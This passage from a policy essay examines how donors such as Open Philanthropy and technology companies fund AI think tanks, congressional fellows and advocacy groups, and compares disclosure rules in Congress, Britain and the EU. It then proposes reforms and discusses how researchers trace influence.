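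The risk is concentrated in the technology centre. Besides Good Ventures' $6 million, it received $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, another funder of work on catastrophic risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. RAND could replace both donors without changing much, but the centre's staff would probably find that harder.

### The proposal that was "not a RAND report"

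In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Jeff Alstott was circulating a plan for Congress to license advanced AI systems. The aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of those systems. Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND and had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On 19 April he emailed the plan to several people at the Omidyar Network. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

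Alstott stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final. He also told Politico that Open Philanthropy's $15 million that spring did not affect RAND's recommendations, and that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes."

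The $5.5 million grant probably did not pay for the proposal. Alstott had shown it to dozens of people by mid-April, so he must have written much of it before the money could have had any effect. Gifts of this size take time to arrange, so he may have known one was coming, but he had worked on AI policy for years and probably would have formed the same opinion about licensing without it.

Hiday's defence of the secrecy is weaker. Researchers often ask for comments on a private draft, but usually from other researchers, whereas 40 congressional staff are the audience for a finished proposal. RAND's guidelines protect its published analysis, and the label placed this document outside that category. The staff who received it still knew that a senior RAND scientist had sent it, and would naturally have taken it more seriously for that reason. Critics of the plan could not respond to it because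 they could not read it.

The argument was public by the autumn. Alstott and Murdick testified to a Senate subcommittee in September about long-term risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post. Members of Congress could question the witnesses and look up who funded them. The staff who read a private draft in April might not have thought to do so.

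### RAND and the executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Earlier that month, Matheny had told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and a major executive action due the following week, the Washington Examiner later reported.

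How much RAND contributed to the order is in dispute. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an explanation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited a December 2023 Politico report, which said that Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in the fourth section. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Cruz added that all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 testimony had ended up in the order.

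The six-out-of-six match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when White House staff must already have written much of the order. He may have recommended to Congress things he knew the White House was planning, whether or not they had been his idea. The better evidence is that Matheny and RAND's own spokesperson both said RAND had contributed. Each had a reason to slant the account, since Matheny was telling his staff that their work mattered and the spokesperson was answering critics.

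Cruz had a reason too, since he wanted to show that the order was part of a plan to censor Americans' speech. His letter is unreliable about RAND's connections. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, though Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. He also described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nine months after Matheny stepped down.

RAND spends most of its time advising federal agencies, so it is no surprise that the White House asked it for help. It is still unclear who paid for the hours. A federal agency that hires RAND has to answer for the expense, unlike a donor who pays for the same drafting. Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order and anyone whose pay came from another organisation. Those two lists would make it much easier to tell who paid.

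RAND's influence also had a limit. The order required developers to report to the government, but it did not include the licensing plan Alstott had shared in April, which would have required them to get the government's permission.

### The Center for a New American Security

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, received much smaller sums. In May 2026 Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* listed a grant of $101,187 for a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to stop military AI from causing a war by miscalculation. This is a good example of a project grant, since the donor knew the subject before paying but could not know what the experts would recommend.

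Open Philanthropy also directed a grant in 2020 specifically to Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Alexa Whaley, a CNAS spokesperson, told Politico that the think tank takes no institutional positions. That rule is common and sensible, but it does little to limit donors' influence, because if each scholar speaks only for himself, a donor can promote an opinion by funding the scholar who holds it.

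CNAS has also taken money from Google, Facebook and Amazon. It accepts contributions only if it keeps full control of the content. The same rules must therefore protect its scholars from both a foundation that wants stricter AI regulation and companies that would have to comply with it.

### Centres that technology companies helped to fund

In February 2024 Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, held a closed meeting with 22 academics. He said he wanted objective experts, not "technology leaders at corporations telling us how to regulate technology." The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that 15 of the 22 had ties to large technology companies and published the list in *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*.

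Four of the 15 came from Stanford HAI, which Google and Microsoft support. One of them, HAI co-director Fei-Fei Li, used to be chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, and in 2018 she warned colleagues there not to mention AI when discussing a Pentagon contract. Another, Erik Brynjolfsson, runs a Stanford laboratory that has received money from Google and its AI division, DeepMind. A third, Rob Reich, pointed to HAI's policy of refusing donations that might compromise its independence or restrain its researchers' views.

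HAI's policy would stop Google from demanding a change to a paper, but HAI could still hire mostly people who get on well with Google. That could happen without anyone having bad motives, since the leading AI researchers of Li's generation often worked at Google because it had the computers.

Even an unconditional donation can be for a particular subject. In 2021 Microsoft gave Ifeoma Ajunwa $690,000 for a research programme on AI and decision-making at the University of North Carolina, where she taught law. She told the Tech Transparency Project that it was an unrestricted gift with no obligations to Microsoft. That may well be true, but Microsoft had presumably read her work before choosing her, just as Open Philanthropy knew Matheny before giving him money to spend as he liked.

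Microsoft Research, Google and DeepMind helped pay for the launch of the AI Now Institute at New York University. The institute later stopped taking money from large technology companies and has become increasingly critical of their efforts to shape policy. This could mean that the money had kept its researchers quiet. It is equally possible that they had already become more critical and either no longer wanted the money or expected to lose it.

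The watchdog's total of 15 still includes AI Now's co-director, Sarah Myers West, because of that launch funding. It also includes Deborah Raji, a prominent critic of the industry who once worked with a Google ethics team, and Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor whose consulting clients include Meta. Feldman's tie is much stronger than West's, because a consultant who upsets a client can lose income. The list is useful for finding possible conflicts, but it counts these ties equally and so gives little indication of how serious each one is.

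### The Searchlight Institute

The Searchlight Institute, a newer Washington think tank, has encouraged Democrats to regulate AI more lightly and has defended building data centres. Its board includes Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia, according to *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026), an investigation by the news site The Lever published in Jacobin. The board's membership had not been public before.

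Searchlight's advice fits Coxe's interest more closely than CSET's advice fits Moskovitz's. Data centres use many Nvidia chips, so Nvidia earns more when companies build more data centres. CSET's researchers, however, have supported export controls even though Good Ventures holds a large stake in Nvidia.

A shared interest does not show that Coxe chose the policy. Plenty of Democrats without shares in Nvidia want more data centres, for the construction jobs or to stay ahead of China, and she may have joined because she already supported the policy. Open Philanthropy's grantees make the same defence, and it is about as plausible in both cases. But Open Philanthropy published its grants to CSET and its reasons for them, while Searchlight's readers did not know who sat on its board until reporters told them. Searchlight could answer part of the criticism by publishing how much Coxe gives and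 when it adopted its position on data centres.

### Have grantees disagreed with their funders?

RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias regardless of who pays. CSET staff must disclose outside interests, which managers record in an internal register, and may have to withdraw from a project. Its research agenda is supposed to come from policymakers' questions and the researchers' own judgement. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, takes no money from companies. Its head of policy, Markus Anderljung, said its donors had never influenced its research agenda.

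These policies deal with donors who try to change an analyst's conclusions, but do much less about donors who influence the debate by choosing which work to fund. Suppose ten analysts hold honest, firm views on whether an AI catastrophe is likely, with five on each side, and a foundation pays the five worried ones to write full-time for three years. Even if none of them changes a sentence to please the foundation, Congress receives three years of careful reports from one side and only what the other five can write in their spare time.

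Published disagreement with a donor is therefore useful but limited evidence. The clearest examples come from CSET. In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" would make AI more dangerous, and hoped CSET would help correct it. In April 2025 CSET held its first spring symposium under the title "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". A funder that controlled CSET would surely have asked for a different title, although a country can try to win without being single-minded.

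CSET's researchers have disagreed with industry too. In 2025, the year of Google.org's gift of at least $1 million, three of them wrote in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" by stopping states from regulating AI. Many technology companies wanted Congress to do that. The same year, a CSET analyst told CNBC that export controls were holding back China's chipmakers. That was unwelcome to Nvidia, but Nvidia gives CSET less than $15,000, so CSET had little funding to lose by disagreeing.

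Open Philanthropy's views have also changed, which makes it harder to say who influenced whom. In 2019 it feared that regulating AI would be premature and possibly harmful, and it listed as a risk of its grant to CSET that the think tank might encourage such regulation. Four years later, researchers it funded at RAND and CNAS were calling for licences. Politico named no licensing advocate at CSET, which had received far more money than either, though it noted that CSET's experts had testified about existential risk. If grants bought support for licensing, one would expect that support to appear first at the think tank that received the most money.

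CSET may soon provide a better test, because it appears to be getting a new largest donor. If money was the main reason CSET studied the most advanced AI systems, that work should shrink as Coefficient's share of its funding does. Toner has instead announced an expanded focus in 2026 on the security and governance of frontier AI. She may be following her researchers' interests, but she may also hope that Coefficient will give again.

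## What must be disclosed, and what can stay private

Senators have to report who pays the fellows in their offices, but House members do not. Federal agencies record the arrangement in an agreement that they keep in their own files. Press coverage tends to cite only one of these three sets of rules.

### The 1970 law covers agencies, not members' offices

The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not support the claim that it allows nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Fortune (2023) reported that claim, and the Washington Examiner gave the same explanation for Horizon's fellows. The act allows a "Federal agency" to borrow staff from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits. That term, as defined in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress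 and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices.

The definition can also include "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch that the federal Office of Personnel Management considers appropriate. But a senator's office is not very similar to the Library of Congress, and both chambers have their own rules on fellows. The press explanation is almost certainly wrong for fellows in Congress, though right for many in agencies.

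*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the act's conditions for agencies. A nonprofit must show the agency that one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The person it lends must have held a career position there for at least 90 days. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The agency must keep a copy of the written agreement but decides for how long. It reports to the Office of Personnel Management only if that office asks.

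There is no public list of these fellows. The Washington Examiner revealed Georgetown's arrangement for Ben Buchanan, the CSET researcher who joined the Biden White House, by obtaining documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes a talent programme, supported by Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, that used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 to place fellows across government. A reporter can request the agreements for such fellows under the Freedom of Information Act, but cannot use it to get a fellow's contract from a senator because it does not apply to Congress.

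### The Senate's form

Senate Rule XLI, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, covers anyone who works for a senator or committee for more than four weeks, and at least eight hours a week, on pay from outside the federal government. The supervisor, usually the senator or the committee's chair or senior minority member, must report the source and amount of that pay.

The current form is the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). The supervisor files it within a week after the fellow's first four weeks, at the end of each quarter, and when the fellow leaves. It goes to the Senate Office of Public Records, where anyone may see it. A full-time fellow who stays more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

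Better-paid fellows must also disclose their personal finances. The salary threshold was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021). Horizon's mid-level salary for 2027 is $130,000, just below even that old figure. Its new senior fellows, who start at $190,000, would probably have to file.

The rule is fairly strict, but senators have not always followed it. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group whose Tim Stretton has criticised fellowships, read all 2,014 forms on file in April 2016. It reported in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* that about 27% did not identify the source of the pay and about 24% did not give the amount. Some offices had filed nothing. Robert Bartolo, an engineer sponsored by the professional society IEEE-USA, worked on clean-vehicle legislation for Senator Bob Casey in 2014–15. POGO found no form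 for him, although Casey's office had filed forms for three earlier fellows.

These figures are ten years old, and compliance may have improved since, though the title of a later POGO article, *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, suggests that enforcement remained a problem. In 2016 the forms were not online, so anyone who wanted to read them had to visit the records office in Washington during business hours.

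### The House's exception

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget, after a House commission concluded that companies and other outsiders should not pay for the House's official business. The House's ethics committee then extended the ban to donated services, because it saw no logical difference between giving an office money and giving it free labour.

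Fellowships are an exception to this ban. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows an office to accept a fellow if the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education and does not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". It defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career education programme who continues to receive their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. That definition fits an engineer on a year's leave better than a Horizon fellow, who leaves a job and receives a new salary. But one of the manual's examples approves a visiting fellow on a stipend, so the committee apparently does not apply the definition strictly.

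The educational test is harder to reconcile with what fellows do, since offices mainly want them for their labour. Senators must apply a similar test by deciding whether a programme exists mainly to educate the fellow or to do the office's work. Most fellowships probably do both, and the senator who decides benefits from the free labour.

A House office does not have to file anything about who pays its fellows. Under a 1990 letter from the House Ethics Committee, the sponsor need only be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023), updated in June 2026, strongly encourages offices to sign an agreement with each fellow but does not require it. It also confirms that fellows do not count towards the limit of 18 permanent staff. Members and their staff may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in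 their own office, but they may choose their fellows.

### Working on a funder's subject

Both chambers already restrict what fellows may work on. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. If the Senate enforced this rule broadly, many AI fellows could not do their jobs.

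Whether this rule applies to a Horizon fellow depends on whether Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Horizon's money, and whether the Senate would treat a couple giving through a foundation as an individual. Horizon's director did not answer when Politico asked in 2023 about Open Philanthropy's share, so a senator who wanted to obey the rule might not have had the figure needed to do so. It also depends on what "interest" means. If it means only a financial interest, the couple's shares in Microsoft and Nvidia could matter, but their views on catastrophic risk would not. If it also includes an interest in policy, a fellow funded mainly by them could hardly work on AI safety at all.

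The six AAAS fellows of 2023 were in a safer position because technology companies gave about 35% of the money, which is not "primarily" on any ordinary reading. A programme that took 51% from the same companies would have had a serious problem, although a fellow's incentives would have been much the same.

House offices should not give fellows work that directly or indirectly benefits their sponsor. In the manual's example, a drug company pays a scientist while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. She could presumably still advise on drug research in general, which could benefit the company indirectly.

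Neither chamber can easily enforce these limits. According to the House manual, House rules technically "cannot be enforced" against people who are not House employees, so the member is responsible. The enforcement cases it describes involve volunteers and outside advisers, including people who helped Newt Gingrich when he was Speaker, but no fellows from established programmes.

POGO found arrangements in the Senate that at least looked like conflicts of interest. John Rivard received $168,000 a year from UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, while he worked for Senator Lamar Alexander. Alexander chaired the subcommittee that decides the laboratory's funding. In 2015 he led a successful effort to give the national laboratories an exemption they wanted from a law on computer spending. POGO did not show that Rivard worked on the exemption, and Alexander already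 had good reason to help the laboratory because it is in Tennessee, the state he represented.

The rules on gifts are much stricter. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Senate Code of Official Conduct* bars Senate aides from knowingly accepting gifts from lobbyists or companies that employ lobbyists, with some exceptions. Google therefore usually could not buy an aide lunch, though it could help pay the salary of a fellow in the same office.

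### What the other records contain

Fellowships are only one way outside money reaches Congress, and the records for the others differ a good deal in how soon they become available and how much detail they include.

| Channel | Who files, and where | When | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate fellow | The supervising senator, with the Office of Public Records | After about five weeks, then quarterly | The sponsor's own donors |
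| House fellow | Nobody | Never | The sponsor, its donors and the pay |
| Agency fellow under the 1970 act | The agency keeps the agreement | Before the assignment starts | The agreement, until someone requests it |
| Sponsored trip | The traveller, with the House Clerk or the Secretary of the Senate | 15 days after returning in the House, 30 in the Senate | Donors to the sponsor's general budget |
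| Registered lobbying | Lobbying firms and employers, with both chambers | 20 days after each quarter | Which officials they met and what they asked for |
| Charity's tax return | The charity, with the Internal Revenue Service | Four and a half months after its year ends, or ten and a half with an extension | Donors' names, except at private foundations |
| House witness | The witness, with the committee | Before the hearing if practicable | Private American funders |
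| Think tank's donor list | The think tank, on its website | Whenever it chooses | Whatever it leaves out |

The travel filings are the most detailed. In the House, an organisation that employs lobbyists can generally pay only for a trip to a one-day event. This may be why a technology trade association's charitable arm, rather than the association itself, took House aides to Austin for three days.

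Lobbying reports are published quickly. By June 2026, NPR had reported that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent $1.02 million (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, carried by Michigan Public). But the reports cover only people who count as lobbyists. To count, an employee has to make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff in 2023, probably did not come close to that threshold through the plan alone. A fellow who briefs the senator she works for is also not lobbying on behalf of a client.

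Tax returns become public only after a delay, and what they disclose depends on the kind of organisation. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so the public can see its large donors and its grants. Horizon, a public charity, lists its larger grants to other organisations and reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but it can remove the donors' names from the public copy. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) advocacy groups have not had to give the tax authorities their donors' names. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company, so it files no charity return of its own, although its tax-exempt affiliates do. CSET does not file one either, because it is part of Georgetown University.

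House witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government money that relate to the subject of the hearing. When RAND's president, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, this rule covered RAND's relevant federal contracts but not its gifts from Open Philanthropy. The Senate has no such rule that applies to all its committees.

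The public has no legal right to see a think tank's donor list, but some think tanks publish more than the law requires. CSET and RAND list their donors, usually giving amounts in broad ranges or not at all.

### Two fellows in the same office

In September 2023 Senator Martin Heinrich had both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS AI fellow. To find out who paid them, a citizen would start at the Senate Office of Public Records. If Heinrich's office followed the disclosure rule, one form would list Horizon as the source of pay, the other would list AAAS, and each would show the amount.

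The next step is harder, because neither organisation's public tax return names its donors. The citizen would have to search databases of other organisations' returns for grants to Horizon. That search would find a grant of $11.84 million from Good Ventures, whose own return would lead to Moskovitz and Tuna. It would also find $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but the citizen could not trace that money further, because the foundation does not have to disclose whose account it came from.

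For the AAAS fellow, the same search should find Horizon's $150,000 contribution, because charities list grants of that size, but it would probably miss the companies' contributions. A gift made directly by a company, instead of through a corporate foundation, need not appear in any public record. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Nvidia do not file charity returns. OpenAI's nonprofit parent does, but its return would list the gift only if the nonprofit, rather than the business it controls, had made it. The official records would therefore lead to a philanthropist two steps away from the AAAS fellow, but could miss all five technology companies, which are only one step away and whose combined share was probably somewhat larger than Horizon's.

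Even the complete funding records for the Horizon fellow would become public late. Good Ventures' accounting year runs from July to June, so it would report a grant paid in July 2026 on a return due in November 2027, or in May 2028 with the usual extension. A fellow who began a one-year placement in summer 2026 would have left before either date.

If both fellows had worked in the House, the citizen would have had no form to start from. The biographies Horizon publishes of its fellows would help, but Horizon could remove them at any time.

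A form can also be accurate but uninformative. Robert Perret worked for Senator Harry Reid from 1996 to 1999, and his paperwork listed the governing board of the University of California as the source of his salary. He had come from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the university managed. POGO connected him to the laboratory through a speech in which Reid thanked him and a post office box in Livermore.

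### How election groups keep donors anonymous

Donors to election groups can stay hidden in the same way. A super PAC must name its donors, but if a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to the super PAC, the super PAC's report will usually list only the 501(c)(4).

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports stricter AI rules, uses this structure. It has passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to three allied super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. Transformer therefore concluded that the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. That follows, but Anthropic's money can still pay for staff and polling, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.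 Transformer's criticism is more persuasive because its main funder, Coefficient, has worries about AI similar to Public First Action's.

Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the other side, takes money directly from its donors and names them. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Michigan Public reported that by June 2026 the PAC had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million on congressional and other races, while Public First's allied groups had spent $16.6 million.

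But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not name its donors. Build American AI has offered social media personalities $5,000 for a single video about the threat from Chinese AI. In June, its director referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denies giving the group anything, and a public donor list would settle the dispute.

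| Group | Type | Position | Are its donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | For stricter AI rules | Only Anthropic, which announced its gift |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | For lighter, national rules | Yes |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | For lighter, national rules | Only Leading the Future is known |

The industry's side has been more open than the safety side about election spending, but Build American AI is at least as secretive as Public First Action about paid persuasion outside elections. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000 to a Public First super PAC, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, although Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue.

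### Britain and the European Union

British MPs must register support worth more than £1,500 in a year from someone outside Parliament, including a researcher's time. They have 28 days to report the donor and the value, and the House of Commons publishes the entry online. MPs' staff who hold a parliamentary pass must also register certain gifts and outside paid work that their access to Parliament could help. The US House requires neither kind of entry for a fellow.

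For several years, a think tank called the Big Innovation Centre ran the secretariat of Britain's all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. Parliament's register of such groups named both the centre and the accountancy, technology and other companies that paid it for this work. An equivalent American entry for the AAAS fellows would have named Microsoft and Google from the first month. Britain is less open about lobbying. Its statutory register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for clients, so a technology company's own lobbyists do not have to register.

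Members of the European Parliament must declare any staff that third parties provide. The European Union's Transparency Register covers organisations that lobby its main institutions, and anyone who wants to meet a European commissioner generally must be registered. Companies report roughly what they spend on lobbying. Nonprofits that do not represent commercial interests must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget.

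Under that threshold, Horizon would almost certainly have had to name Good Ventures in the year of its largest grant. AAAS would not have had to name the companies that funded its cohort, because their gifts were tiny compared with its whole budget.

The European register also leaves out what lobbyists ask for. In September 2022 OpenAI gave European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's planned AI Act. The public learned about the paper nine months later, when Time magazine obtained it through a freedom of information request. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly calling for AI regulation. A register entry would have shown that OpenAI was lobbying on the AI Act, but not that it was asking for lighter treatment of its own product.

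### Four possible reforms

The simplest reform would be to require offices to name the original donors, in line with the full disclosure that the former congressman David Skaggs wanted. The House could adopt the Senate's form, both chambers could put the forms online, and each form could have an extra line for anyone who supplied more than a tenth of the programme's budget. Applying the threshold to the programme's budget, not the whole organisation's, would stop a large society such as AAAS from leaving out a major programme donor who gave only a small share of the society's total funds. The reform would add a few pages of paperwork per fellow each year.

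Donors would object that publicity exposes them to harassment, and some would stop giving. The Supreme Court took this concern seriously in 2021, when it struck down California's demand that charities give the state their confidential donor lists. But that demand applied to every charity that raised money in California, and a rule for organisations that choose to put staff inside Congress would be much narrower and probably easier to defend. Donors could still avoid disclosure by giving just under the threshold, or by giving through a donor-advised fund if the rule didn't require the programme to ask who was behind the account.

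Stretton would go further and keep fellows from working on subjects in which their backers have a policy interest. Both chambers could do much of this by enforcing their present rules. A ban would remove the most obvious conflicts, such as a laboratory's employee working for the senator who sets its budget. But extending it to policy interests would keep Congress's AI specialists from working on AI. A rule limited to financial interests, together with disclosure of what the funder wants, seems more workable.

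A ban on company money would cost existing programmes little. TechCongress already operates without it, and the companies probably paid only about $191,000 towards the first AAAS cohort. But companies could spend the same money on trips or lobbyists, and the programmes would depend more on foundations with their own views on AI. A ban would also not cover personal donations from company founders. If Anthropic's founders carry out their pledges to give away most of their shares, these donations could pay for many more fellows than the five companies ever did.

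Congress could also pay for the expertise itself. The Office of Technology Assessment's final annual budget would be about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves estimates that a modern equivalent would cost nearly $100 million, about 1.4% of what Congress spends on the legislative branch. Germany kept its own version of the office, which helped its parliament publish a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Transformer also suggests more committee staff and a larger technology team at the Government Accountability Office.

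The main objection is political, since few members want to tell voters that Congress needs more employees. A new office would also face the same complaints as the old one. Graves thinks it would have to adapt to a Congress where committees matter less than in the 1990s.

The House already has a precedent for a cheaper option. The Committee on House Administration's handbook describes a programme that places disabled veterans and members of the families of fallen service members in House offices for two years. The House's Chief Administrative Officer pays them, and they do not count towards a member's staff limit. A similar programme for 20 technologists, at Horizon's mid-level pay and benefits, would cost about $3.06 million a year, or roughly 3% of Graves's estimate. Members would get much the same help as they do now, but without relying on a donor. They might get less of it, because a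 public programme would have to compete for money every year with Congress's other underfunded needs.

### Requests for federal inquiries

In 2026 some members of Congress became interested in who funds AI advocacy, mostly in foreign funders. On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other Republicans wrote to Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, asking the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI infrastructure and technology policy have broken disclosure laws. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) also asks whether any group lobbying on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who act politically for foreign interests to say so.

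The letter relies heavily on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and names Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds left-wing organisations. It does not mention fellowships, Horizon or Coefficient. It is mainly about opposition to data centres and to American AI development, so even a thorough investigation might reveal little about who pays staff in congressional offices. The Justice Department also does not have to act on the letter's request.

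Congress has looked into nonprofits' money in fields other than AI policy. *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, records that in May 2026 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal 501(c)(4), over payments to online personalities. The same month, the Ways and Means Committee wrote to three groups about their links to Singham. The tracker's entries from late March to mid-May include no inquiry into the funding of AI policy work.

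Democrats won both chambers in November and will control committee subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the technology investigations that lawmakers have said they will pursue. The entries from 23 November to 1 December concern Nvidia's compliance with export controls, President Trump's part in reinstating its chief executive, Google's dealings with schools, and companies that sell surveillance tools to the Department of Homeland Security. None of these entries concerns who pays for AI fellows, think tanks or campaigns.

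## How influence is traced and tested

If every congressional office named the original donors behind its fellows, the public would know who paid for them but not whether the money changed anything Congress did. Writers on both sides of the AI debate tend to treat proof of funding as proof that it had influence.

### Links, access and effects

A link is a tie between a donor and someone in government, such as a grant, a salary or a former job. A tax return or a biography is usually enough to prove it. Access means the donor's money helped someone reach a decision-maker, and the evidence might be a calendar, a guest list or an email. An effect means the money changed a decision. To prove one, a researcher has to work out what would have happened without the money.

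Senator Jim Banks's bill on chip exports shows that links and access can be documented without proof of an effect. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow, which is a link, and working in a senator's office gives someone about as much access as anyone can have. But nobody has shown that Banks wouldn't have written the bill without the fellow. Politico's 2023 investigation likewise documented many links and a good deal of access, but hardly any effects.

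Some effects are almost impossible to see. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of company donations to nonprofits, points out that much lobbying aims to stop a change, so when it succeeds nothing happens. Meetings and phone calls also leave few records for researchers to examine. A lack of proven effects is therefore only weak evidence that a donor had no influence, and it is not evidence of hidden influence.

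### How researchers trace influence, and what goes wrong

Researchers usually start with grants, because foundations have to list them on their tax returns. Bertrand and colleagues found that a company foundation's list gives each recipient's name, city and state but not its tax number, so they had to match the names to a national list of nonprofits. This matching can confuse two charities or miss one that has changed its name. The researchers also had to leave out gifts that companies and executives made directly, because they could not trace them, although a company with something to hide would probably prefer to give that way. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the researchers consider charitable grants "virtually undetectable" for citizens and officials who lack detailed data.

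Staff biographies can show who used to work for whom. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2011) matched the names on lobbying reports to a professional directory and to congressional salary records. Automated matching sometimes confuses two people with the same name or misses a real connection. These errors mostly make the estimated effect too small in a study of thousands of lobbyists, but a mistaken match in an article about one person makes the accusation false.

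Leaked documents are better evidence of what people intended than of whether they succeeded. In a 2010 email about grantees who would defend Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, a company executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the information's credibility. The email is strong evidence of a plan to hide Monsanto's link to the grantees, but it does not show that any regulator believed them. People also exaggerate their own importance in private.

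Comparing texts comes closer to measuring an effect. A researcher can turn each document into a list of numbers that records how often certain words appear, and then calculate how similar the lists are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the documents' length. Suppose a think tank's memo uses "licence" three times and "audit" once. A bill that uses "licence" six times and "audit" twice would score 1 against the memo, because the proportions are the same. A bill that uses "licence" once and "audit" three times would score 0.6.

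A high similarity score does not show who copied whom. Both authors may have copied an older law, or they may be using the same words to argue opposite positions. A low score does not rule out influence in Congress, because attorneys there turn policy ideas into statutory language. A bill could carry out a think tank's entire proposal without containing one of its sentences. Bertrand and colleagues faced a similar problem with federal regulations, where changing one word can matter a great deal, so they compared companies' comments with the agency's published explanation of a rule instead of the rule itself.

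The paper's best example concerns a rule to limit speculative trading by banks. Wells Fargo complained that the draft would require checks on every transaction. The regulator said several commenters had raised this concern, and replaced the phrase "purchase or sale" with a reference to a trading desk's "underwriting position". This is much better evidence than a similarity score, because the regulator explained why it made the change. It still does not show that the change depended on Wells Fargo's comment, since others had raised the same concern.

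### Maps of who knows whom

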